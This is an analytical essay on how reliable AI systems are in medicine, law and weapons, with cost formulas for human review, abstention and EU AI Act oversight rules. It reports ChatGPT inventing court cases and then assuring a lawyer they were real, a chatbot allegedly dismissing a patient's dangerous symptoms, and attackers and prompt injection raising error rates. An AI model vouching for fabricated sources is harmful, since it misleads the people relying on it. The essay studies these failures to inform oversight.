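When a patient asks a chatbot about chest pain, the model may be wrong, the patient may leave out a symptom or ignore a correct answer, or their exchange may let a mistake through, for example because nobody asks a follow-up question. Researchers have separated these sources of error most carefully in medicine. In law, the main evidence is a list of court decisions, and in the military it is mostly a public argument about whether the systems are ready.

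### Members of the public with a chatbot

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial at Oxford with 1,298 UK adults. Participants read about a health problem, imagined having it, and decided what care they needed and which conditions might explain it. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions.

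Three of the groups talked to a chatbot that ran on GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 responses.

When given the scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time. People who used the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right action less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using the models, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs, which works out to naming one in just under half of its responses.

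The conversations show where the right answers went missing.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while talking to a person | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Model alone chooses the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |

With GPT-4o, accuracy fell by 29 percentage points because the model never mentioned a relevant condition in the conversation, and by at least 31 more between the conversation and the person's final answer.

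Users caused part of the first loss. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that in 16 of them the opening message left out necessary information. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. Two people described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One got the correct advice to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room. The rewording experiments measured the same fragility in tasks with much less at stake.

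The second loss is harder to attribute to either the models or the participants. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were right. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were right. Picking at random from the models' suggestions would have given a right answer about 34% of the time, so participants were barely better than chance at recognising the good ones. A chatbot that offers several possibilities leaves the hardest step, choosing between them, to the user, who is least able to do it.

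The comparison with the models alone is somewhat unfair to the users, because the models received a complete description written by doctors, which no patient provides. The control group is a better guide, and it shows that the chatbots didn't help. The models were also a large source of error on the course of action, since they chose wrongly 44% of the time even when given the whole scenario.

Tests without human participants would not have revealed the problem. Bean and colleagues gave the models 236 exam questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80% on questions about a condition while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario. (Exam scores have other weaknesses, including the drop when the expected answer is missing.) The researchers also replaced the participants with language models that played patients. These simulated patients named a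 relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than people did, and their results barely predicted which scenarios real people would find hard.

The trial ran from August to October 2024, and all three models are now old. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to score higher on medical tests but say it is unclear whether users would benefit. The trial also used imagined symptoms, such as a headache, so it cannot show how people behave with real ones. Someone in pain might describe their symptoms more carefully, or might panic.

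### ChatGPT Health and two emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, a team at Mount Sinai in New York began to test its triage, meaning its advice on how urgently a patient needs care. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, used 30 scenarios. Each came in one version with only symptoms and history and another that added findings such as blood tests. The team then varied the patient's race and sex, whether a friend or relative had played down or exaggerated the problem, and whether something such as a lack of insurance made it hard to get care. This gave 16 variants of each of the 60 descriptions, or 960 responses. The chatbot had to choose one of four levels:

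- A: monitor the problem at home
- B: see a doctor within weeks
- C: see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours
- D: go to the emergency department now

In clear emergencies, where the only right answer was the emergency department, ChatGPT Health chose a less urgent level in 33 of 64 responses (51.6%), each time the next one down. It also overstated the urgency of 64.8% of the cases that patients could have managed at home, though it sent none of them to the emergency department.

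The 51.6% comes from only two conditions, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a separate set of 128 responses about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, the chatbot never underrated the emergency. The chatbot seems to have recognised well-known emergencies and had trouble with conditions whose danger depends on how they develop. In one asthma response, it mentioned that the patient's carbon dioxide was slightly high, an early sign that breathing is failing, but then listed "still speaking in full sentences" as a reassuring sign.

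Another result looks more like ordinary fragility. When the model was given only a description of a 27-year-old who said he had thought about taking a lot of pills, a banner offering a crisis line appeared in all 16 responses. When the researchers added normal blood test results, which have no bearing on the risk of suicide, the banner appeared in none. Only four of the 14 descriptions of suicidal thoughts ever triggered it. The banner is part of the product around the model, so the product may be at fault even if the model recognised the danger.

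In borderline cases, where two levels were acceptable, a friend's or relative's opinion raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%, but 30 of the 32 changes stayed within the acceptable range.

### OpenAI's reply and the replication

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew (2026) that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Medical Economics, the company said it had built the product for conversations where patients answer follow-up questions, and that only a limited number of people could use it so far. The test did forbid follow-up questions, and it made the chatbot answer by choosing a letter.

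In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues at Macquarie University in Australia examined how much this mattered. They gave six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the original descriptions with the original prompt. They then rewrote each description as a patient might put it and let the models answer freely. Two language models converted the free answers into letters. The table shows how many responses to the four emergency descriptions recommended less than emergency care. Where the two grading models disagreed, it gives both counts.

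| | ChatGPT Health | Six models, original prompt | Six models, patient's wording, free answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 of 16 | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Asthma, with measurements | 13 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 4 or 5 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 6 or 9 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, with blood tests | 5 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

The six models underrated 17% of the emergencies with the original prompt and 50% when they could answer freely. When the researchers kept the patient's wording but asked for a single-letter answer, the rate fell to 21%.

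Many of the "misses" in free answers were fairly sensible advice. The models' typical advice to the patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis and no test results was to check his glucose and ketones at once, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or he couldn't take them. The graders had to reduce this to one letter and often chose C. About 60% of all free answers similarly depended on something the patient still had to check or report.

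The standard is also open to dispute, since a doctor who audited the Macquarie study disagreed that the asthma case was a clear emergency. If that doctor is right, most of ChatGPT Health's 33 errors were defensible.

Even if the labels are correct, 64 responses to four descriptions tell us much less than 64 separate emergencies would. When *n* responses come in groups of *m*, and ρ is the correlation between responses in the same group, they carry roughly as much information as

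n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

independent ones. ChatGPT Health's results in the table imply a ρ of about 0.6, so its 64 responses are worth 64/(1 + 15 × 0.6), or about six. The 51.6% is therefore a very poor estimate of how often the chatbot would miss an emergency.

But the replication doesn't establish how well ChatGPT Health performs, because Fraile Navarro and colleagues couldn't get access to it and tested other models. It also doesn't show that real conversations go better. Ramaswamy and colleagues cite the Oxford trial to argue that they would go worse, because patients describe their symptoms less completely. OpenAI replies that its chatbot asks for missing details. To settle this, researchers would have to test the product in full conversations, with real people or with patients' answers prepared in advance.

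### More favourable medical results

Newer models have missed fewer emergencies in other tests. Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues (2026), in *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots*, found that the chatbots underrated 23 of 415 psychiatric emergencies (5.5%), each time recommending care within 24 to 48 hours. Overall, 97% of their errors were on the cautious side. This caution made them less accurate on less urgent cases, and they got only 19.6% of the cases that needed an assessment within a week exactly right. They reported high confidence in 95.6% of their answers, including all 23 missed emergencies, so their confidence did not help identify the errors.

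The messages in that test contained every relevant fact and had a median length of 564 words, far more than most people in a crisis would write. The right answers were also less certain than the percentages suggest, because two clinicians rating the same case agreed only 63% of the time.

The gap between models can be large. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reports that, on questions about breathing problems, ChatGPT-5.5 underrated four of 50 high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash eight and Grok 4.1 eleven.

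OpenAI's own *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) reports the most favourable comparison with doctors. Physicians wrote replies to representative health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. Other physicians then compared these with replies from several models, reviewing 3,500 replies in all. They rated replies from GPT-5.5 Instant, the model that free users get, above the physicians' on every criterion, including accuracy and completeness. They also found the model less likely to miss a warning sign or fail to ask for information it needed.

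This is good evidence that a current model can write a better reply to a health question than a doctor typing without AI, but weaker evidence about patient care. Writing such replies is a chatbot's ordinary task but only a small part of a doctor's job, and nobody followed patients to see what they did next. OpenAI also chose the conversations and the criteria, and it uses physicians' feedback on the same qualities to improve its models. OpenAI reports that the share of health replies in which its monitors flagged a possible factual problem fell by 71% in two months. It doesn't give the starting rate, so the share could have fallen from 10% to 2.9% or from 1% to 0.29%.

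Access to a good model doesn't necessarily make doctors more accurate. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no more accurately with AI than without it, and another in which a language model only slightly improved physicians' diagnoses. In both, the AI did better alone than the doctors did with its help. The doctors had the expertise that the Oxford participants lacked, so inexperience can't be the whole reason people fail to benefit from a model's correct answers.

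Patients don't always act on correct advice either. *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a systematic review, includes a study in which 53% of the patients whom the tool classed as emergencies didn't visit an emergency department within 48 hours. The review also found that the tools underrated the urgency of between 2% and 17.2% of cases, depending on the study. No study reported a serious injury or death attributed to the AI.

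In July 2026 OpenAI began offering its health features to all adult users in the United States. OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026) says that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health every week, and warns that it can still make mistakes. If one in a million of those users got a dangerous reply each week, about 300 people a week would be affected. The day before the launch, Scott Winters, a former Florida pastor, sued the company, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. He alleges that GPT-4o dismissed his dizziness and changes in blood pressure and talked him out of getting care for a condition that nearly killed him. His claims concern an older model and can't show how often such harm occurs.

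None of these tests included false medical papers like those about bixonimania, so they also can't show how safely a chatbot answers when its sources are wrong.

### How an invented case reaches a court

Lawyers support arguments by citing earlier decisions. A citation has a fixed form, with the names of two parties, a volume, a series of law reports, a page and a year. Language models learn this form easily, but the form doesn't show which decision, if any, supports a particular argument. A lawyer who asks for a case that supports a weak argument may be wrongly assuming that one exists. If none does, a model that always tries to answer will still produce a citation that looks right.

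The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a passenger's claim against an airline in a New York federal court. In 2023 the passenger's lawyers filed a brief citing six made-up decisions generated by ChatGPT. The airline's lawyers couldn't find the decisions, and the judge ordered the passenger's lawyers to supply copies. Steven Schwartz, the lawyer who did the research, had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it had answered that they were. The lawyers then filed the purported text of the decisions, which also came from ChatGPT. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

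ChatGPT made the original error and then confirmed it. Schwartz made a worse one by asking the same system again, which is not an independent check, when he could have looked up the decisions in a legal database in a few minutes. He wasn't admitted to practise in that court, so a colleague signed the brief, also without reading the cases, which removed another safeguard.

Invented cases are the easiest legal hallucinations to catch because a search for them finds nothing, but someone has to read a real case to discover that it doesn't support the argument. Stanford researchers counted both kinds of error when they tested specialised legal research tools in 2024. The tools searched real legal databases but still hallucinated on 17% to 33% of the questions. The tools have since changed, so current rates may differ.

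### What Charlotin's database counts

Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on material invented by AI. By August 2026 it held more than 1,400 cases from courts around the world. The number of new decisions had risen steeply, then levelled off at 350 to 400 a quarter, or about four a day.

These figures prove that the problem persists three years after *Mata* made it famous. They can't show how often AI-assisted filings contain invented material. Let *N* be the number of such filings in a year, *h* the share that contain something invented, and *d* the share of those that lead to a decision in the database. The yearly count is then

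D = N × h × d

At the current pace, there are about 1,500 recorded decisions a year (*D*) about filings that contain invented material. If half of the affected filings lead to a recorded decision, about 3,000 filings a year are affected. That would be 3% of AI-assisted filings if lawyers and litigants made 100,000 a year, but 0.06% if they made 5 million. Nobody knows the actual number (*N*), because people rarely have to say that they used AI.

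The levelling off is just as hard to interpret. People may have become more careful, or models may invent fewer cases while more people use them. Or opponents and judges may be catching the same share of a stable number of errors, or tired judges may now strike out fake citations without writing a decision. If *d* fell, the problem would look smaller even if it hadn't shrunk.

The database is also a poor guide to who is at fault, because it includes people who represent themselves as well as lawyers. A lawyer has a professional duty to check citations, while a self-represented litigant may not know that they need checking or how to do it. The database also records only the errors a court noticed, so it probably overrepresents fake cases relative to real cases that a brief misdescribes.

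Researchers could estimate an error rate by taking a random sample of filings, checking every citation and asking which filings AI had helped to write. They would also need to check filings written without AI, since lawyers miscited cases long before chatbots existed.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The main evidence about current language models in weapons is what a developer and its customer said during a dispute. There is no public trial for weapons like the one in Oxford, and no database like Charlotin's.

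Anthropic had supplied Claude for uses including work on classified networks to the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. In early 2026 the department demanded terms allowing any lawful use. Anthropic wanted to keep two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement.

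Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out the company's reasons in a public statement on 26 February. He supported partially autonomous weapons such as those used in Ukraine, and wrote that fully autonomous ones might prove critical to national defence. But he argued that today's leading models aren't reliable enough to control fully autonomous weapons, and that using them this way would endanger American troops and civilians. He added that, without proper oversight, such weapons can't be relied on to exercise the judgement of trained soldiers, and that the necessary safeguards don't yet exist. He wrote that Anthropic had offered to work with the department to make the systems more reliable, but the department had not accepted.

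Earlier the same day, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, had publicly written that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he said is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. He said it wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes and would not let a company dictate its operational decisions. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic sued in March. The lawsuits concern the government's powers and Anthropic's rights, so their outcome wouldn't show whether the models are reliable.

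Neither the department nor Anthropic publicly proposed to let Claude choose targets by itself at that point, but they disagreed about who should decide when that changes. The department's policy, Directive 3000.09, requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't ban weapons that select their own targets, so a promise to stay within the law would leave the department free to build them. The government argues that elected leaders and military commanders should make such choices and that a supplier can't be allowed a veto in the middle of an operation, while Anthropic argues that a supplier needn't sell a product for a purpose it considers unsafe.

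### How reliable a weapon would have to be

Amodei's statement gave no failure rate, and Anthropic has published no test of Claude controlling weapons. The company knows its models well and gave up business by making the claim, which makes it somewhat more credible. But Anthropic also markets itself as the careful developer, so the claim wasn't entirely against its interest.

The general argument for caution doesn't depend on Anthropic's word. Suppose that a share *b* of the vehicles a weapon examines are hostile, that it recognises a share *s* of those, and that it mistakes a share *f* of the harmless ones for hostile. The share of its attacks that hit a hostile vehicle is

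bs / [bs + (1 − b)f]

In a hypothetical case, 20 of 10,000 vehicles are hostile and an AI system classifies 99% of each kind correctly. It would attack about 20 hostile vehicles and 100 harmless ones, so five out of six attacks would be mistakes. A person who checked each target could prevent most of these mistakes, but only with better information than the system had.

War also combines conditions in which AI systems do worst. Battlefields differ from training data, and an enemy will search for inputs that fool the system, as the adversaries did with KataGo. If thousands of weapons run on the same model, an enemy who finds one blind spot can use it against all of them.

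One argument against rejecting all AI weapons is that soldiers also kill the wrong people, through fear, exhaustion or bad information, so the weapons should be compared with them. A system that intercepts incoming missiles has a far narrower task than a language model choosing targets in a city, and developers can test it much more thoroughly. Some attacks also arrive too quickly for a person to decide how to respond. These are good reasons to judge each weapon by its task, but they don't show that a general-purpose language model is ready for any of these tasks.

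An accident from before language models shows how several sources of error combine. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. According to the British Ministry of Defence's inquiry, the Patriot system classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, because its criteria for such missiles were too broad. The jet's identification equipment had probably failed, so it didn't respond when the battery checked whether it was friendly. The battery's crew had trained to recognise generic threats and had little practice at spotting false alarms. Part of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew lacked a fuller picture of the aircraft nearby.

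The Patriot's software misclassified the jet. The crew believed the classification, and the missing equipment and their training had left them little reason to doubt it. The crew decided to launch, so the weapon would have satisfied a rule that only required a person to approve each attack.

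## Deciding when an AI's decision can be relied on

A person approved the Patriot launch in Kuwait, but that didn't prevent the error. Human review makes a system safer only if the reviewer catches its mistakes, and is worth paying for only if catching them saves more than the review costs. An organisation can estimate both before deciding how far to trust a system.

### When review pays

Suppose that an AI system makes a wrong decision in a share *p* of cases and that each error causes an average loss of *L*. Without review, the expected loss is *pL* per case. A reviewer who misses a share *m* of the errors prevents the rest, so if the review costs *c* per case, it pays when

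(1 − m) × p × L > c

Suppose, as an invented example, that an AI system gets 2% of cases wrong, each error costs 10,000 and reviewing a case costs 50. Errors then cost an average of 200 per case. A reviewer who misses 40% of them saves 120 per case, a net gain of 70, while one who misses 90% saves only 20, a net loss of 30. Review saves money only if the reviewer misses fewer than 75% of the errors.

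The formula leaves out false alarms, in which a reviewer overturns a correct decision. Even a low rate of these can matter, because the system gets 98% of cases right. If the reviewer wrongly overturned 1% of those, and each mistake also cost 10,000, the extra loss would average 98 per case, more than the better reviewer's net gain of 70.

The same model may need review in one job and not in another. In this example, an error rate of 0.2% would mean an expected loss of 20 per case, so review at 50 per case wouldn't be worth it even if the reviewer caught every error. If each error cost a million, the expected loss would be 2,000 per case, and review would be worth its cost if the reviewer caught more than 2.5% of the errors.

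### When some cases come from attackers

If a share *a* of the cases is hostile and attacks succeed at rate *q*, the error rate becomes

(1 − a)p + aq

Suppose *p* is still 2%, 5% of cases are hostile and 60% of attacks succeed. The error rate is then 0.95 × 2% + 0.05 × 60%, or 4.9%. If the developer cut errors on ordinary cases by 90%, the total would fall only to about 3.2%. A test on ordinary cases would therefore miss most of the risk.

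These values can change quickly. An attacker who finds a method that works will use it again, which raises both *a* and *q*. Attackers also choose the cases where success is worth most to them, so the errors they cause may do more harm than the average *L*. Hostile cases may be rare for a tool that reads only documents written by an organization's own staff, but they are likely for one that handles refund claims from strangers.

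### How many errors reviewers miss

The least certain number in the formula is usually *m*. People tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, a tendency researchers call automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the system didn't flag.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that gives unusually clear figures for errors of commission. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggestion they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how many mammograms the radiologists rated correctly.

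| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion correct | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If these figures carried over to the invented example, the most experienced radiologists would save 91 per case and the least experienced about 40, so a fee of 50 would be worth paying only for the most experienced. The comparison is rough because nearly a third of the later suggestions were wrong, far more than in a usable product, and nobody knows whether radiologists would be more or less alert if errors were rare.

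Other experiments help explain when people check AI suggestions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they had a favourable attitude to AI. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public. Participants made an identification, saw an AI recommendation and could then change their answer. They switched to a wrong recommendation at a rate of 3.9% in one group and 9.0% in the other. These rates may be low partly because everyone had to commit to an answer first. The experiment didn't measure errors of omission.

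The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) collected nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine gave online workers tasks in which they had no stake, such as judging whether a criminal would reoffend. All four that found no bias gave experts tasks that fitted their jobs. Expertise and a reason to care therefore seem to reduce the bias, although experts in the mammogram experiment still followed bad advice in their own field.

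Even attentive reviewers may be unable to recognise an error. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) gave people AI suggestions on questions where the model had low confidence. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the model's 37.7%. But the gain came mainly from people adopting correct suggestions, and they seldom managed to override wrong ones.

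Organisations can lower *m* by having reviewers decide before they see the AI's answer. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that this reduces over-reliance. It takes longer, but in the invented example, cutting the miss rate from 90% to 40% would be worth up to 100 more per case. Having the system explain its answer is less dependable, because explanations can increase over-reliance. They reduce it mainly when checking the answer is much easier than solving the problem.

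### Why a second model is a weak second opinion

A second AI system is a cheaper reviewer than a person, but it may make the same mistakes, as the AI manager of Anthropic's shop often did. If two systems each err at rate *p* and the correlation between their errors is ρ, both are wrong in a share

p² + ρp(1 − p)

of cases. When *p* is 10%, a correlation of 0.56 raises that share from 1% to 6%.

Two copies of one model have the same weights, so they give each possible answer to a question the same probability and differ only in which answer is randomly chosen. Every copy therefore has the same blind spots. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) measured how closely errors matched on questions that call for a rough numerical estimate, and found a correlation of about 0.91 between two runs of the same model and 0.59 between different models.

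Buying the second model from another company helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. The overlap in errors is probably due in part to companies training on much of the same text with similar methods.

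The pattern holds for recent leading models. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56. The same calculation that made ChatGPT Health's 64 responses worth about six makes these three judges worth about 1.4 independent ones. Errors of leading and small open-weight models had a correlation of only 0.07, but the weaker judges were wrong too often for adding them to improve the result on this test. The majority was right 93.3% of the time with the three leading judges and 91.5% with a mixed panel of 11.

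Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine models from seven families were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones when judging whether one sentence follows from another. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models missed a legal question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The table compares majority votes with the best single model in each panel.

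| Source | Task | Models | Best single model | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Sentence pairs, first set | 9 | 71.8% | 72.0% |
| Kohli | Sentence pairs, second set | 9 | 84.2% | 77.7% |
| Kohli | Better of two responses | 9 | 95.5% | 92.7% |
| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* | Legal questions | 15 | 90.5% | 84.3% |

The comparison slightly favours the single models, because a user needs test results to know which one is best. But no voting method can correct an error that every model makes. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found that all 67 models tested, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, failed the same 17 of 330 mathematics problems, so choosing among their answers could not give a score above 94.8%.

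A person usually adds more as a second opinion on an AI's decision than another AI does. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) compared a pair of specially trained models with the majority view of a group of experts on 89 research pitches. The models judged 56 correctly and the experts 37. Both were wrong on 20, close to the 19 or so expected if their errors were independent, so there was almost no sign of shared blind spots.

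People's errors aren't fully independent either. In a cancer diagnosis experiment, *Tool and Trainer?* (2025) found that majority votes of people without AI were right 70.5% of the time, but would have been right 75.6% of the time if their errors had been independent. The shortfall was about 5 percentage points, compared with 7 to 22 for Kohli's models, although the tasks differ.

Shared errors also matter when many organisations use similar systems, because an applicant wrongly rejected by one may be rejected by the others too. Kim and colleagues simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of the same applicants. If 20 firms chose at random, only 0.3% of applicants (0.75²⁰) would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of this agreement is reasonable, since a poorly qualified applicant should rank low everywhere.

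### Abstention, local tests and smaller losses

A system doesn't have to decide every case. It can abstain and pass the hard ones to a person. If *s* is its chance of being right and *k* is the full cost of having a person decide, including that person's errors, the system should decide only when

s > 1 − k/L

With *L* at 10,000 and *k* at 500, the AI should abstain whenever its chance of being right is below 95%. This works only if its confidence is well calibrated and separates right answers from wrong ones. Xu and colleagues found that their model's confidence was about the same for right and wrong answers. Using that confidence to decide which questions to give to people raised accuracy only from 68.9% to 69.3%. The possible gain was also limited because people were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9% of the questions.

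Disagreement between models can be a better signal. Kohli's nine models were right 90.9% of the time when they all agreed and 63.1% of the time when any of them differed. A system that referred every disagreement to people would have passed on 681 of the 1,000 items and still got 29 of the remaining 319 wrong, so agreement justifies more confidence but not skipping all checks.

To estimate *p*, an organisation should test the system on a random sample of its own recent cases, because published benchmarks use other people's cases. It should compare the system's answers with those of people who haven't seen them. Small samples leave a lot of doubt, since four errors in 200 cases would fit a true error rate anywhere from about 0.5% to 5%. The organisation can estimate *m* by mixing known errors into its reviewers' normal work, and *q* by having people attack the system. A new model or a change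 in the cases can alter all three, so the tests need repeating after either.

The other approach is to reduce *L*. If staff discover a share *v* of the errors in time and undo each of them at cost *u*, the average loss per error becomes

(1 − v)L + vu

Suppose a bank holds payments for a day, which lets it reverse 80% of the wrong ones at a cost of 100 each. The average loss per wrong payment falls from 10,000 to 2,080, and the expected loss per case from 200 to about 42. Even perfect review at 50 per case would then cost more than it saved. Narrow permissions also reduce the loss from a wrong decision, and they limit what a prompt injection can do. A refund agent with a payout limit of 200 can lose at most 200 on one claim. Neither method helps much when the harm is immediate and irreversible, as with a missile launch.

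### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act has rules on accuracy, robustness and human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI for listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and AI in products that already have to meet EU safety rules, such as medical devices. The Act doesn't cover systems used exclusively for military purposes.

*Article 15* of the EU AI Act (European Commission) requires providers to design high-risk systems with an "appropriate" level of accuracy and robustness, and to keep both consistent throughout the system's life. Providers must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured this. The system must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and providers may use measures such as backups to achieve this. It must also resist attackers, including those who use adversarial inputs or tamper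 with the training data.

The rule on human oversight is in the European Commission's *Article 14*. Providers have to make it possible for the people who oversee a system to:

- understand its abilities and limits and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system safely

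When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

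None of these articles sets a maximum error rate. The accuracy figure in the instructions gives a buyer a starting estimate of *p*, but it may not hold for the buyer's own cases. The requirement on automation bias is weaker still, because a reviewer can be aware of the bias and still miss errors. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law's focus on providers doesn't deal adequately with two causes of the bias, the design of the system and the context in which people use it. An employer can contribute to the bias, for example, by rushing reviewers to clear a queue of cases.

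Most of these duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national arrangements for checking compliance were late. They will now apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027, instead of August 2026, and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028, instead of August 2027. High-risk systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

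### The error rate of the people being replaced

Whether an AI system's error rate is acceptable depends on the error rate of the current process, which critics often leave out. A 2% error rate is bad if the current staff err 1% of the time and good if they err 5% of the time. In the mammogram experiment, even the most experienced radiologists gave the wrong rating about 18% of the time when shown a correct suggestion. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* cites an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable more than half a million people a year in the United States. That number shows the scale of the problem, but it isn't an error rate, which would require knowing how many diagnoses doctors made.

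The comparison should include the size of the losses as well as the number of errors. Suppose staff err in 3% of cases at an average cost of 5,000 per error, and an AI system errs in 2% at an average cost of 10,000. The staff's errors cost an average of 150 per case and the system's cost 200, even though the system makes fewer. This can happen if people make mostly small mistakes while the AI occasionally does something absurd. The system may still be the better choice if it is much cheaper to run.

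When an AI is better than people at a task, having people review all of its decisions can make the results worse. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than the better of the two alone. The combination did 0.54 worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger, and 0.46 better than the people alone when the people were stronger. Human review is therefore most useful on the kinds of case where people outperform the system, which an overall average won't identify.

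An organisation can fairly compare its staff with an AI by giving both the same recent cases and having experts mark the answers without knowing which came from the AI. The staff should work under their normal time pressure, since the AI would be replacing their everyday work. It is best to do this before the switch, because afterwards there may be nobody left who does the job the old way.
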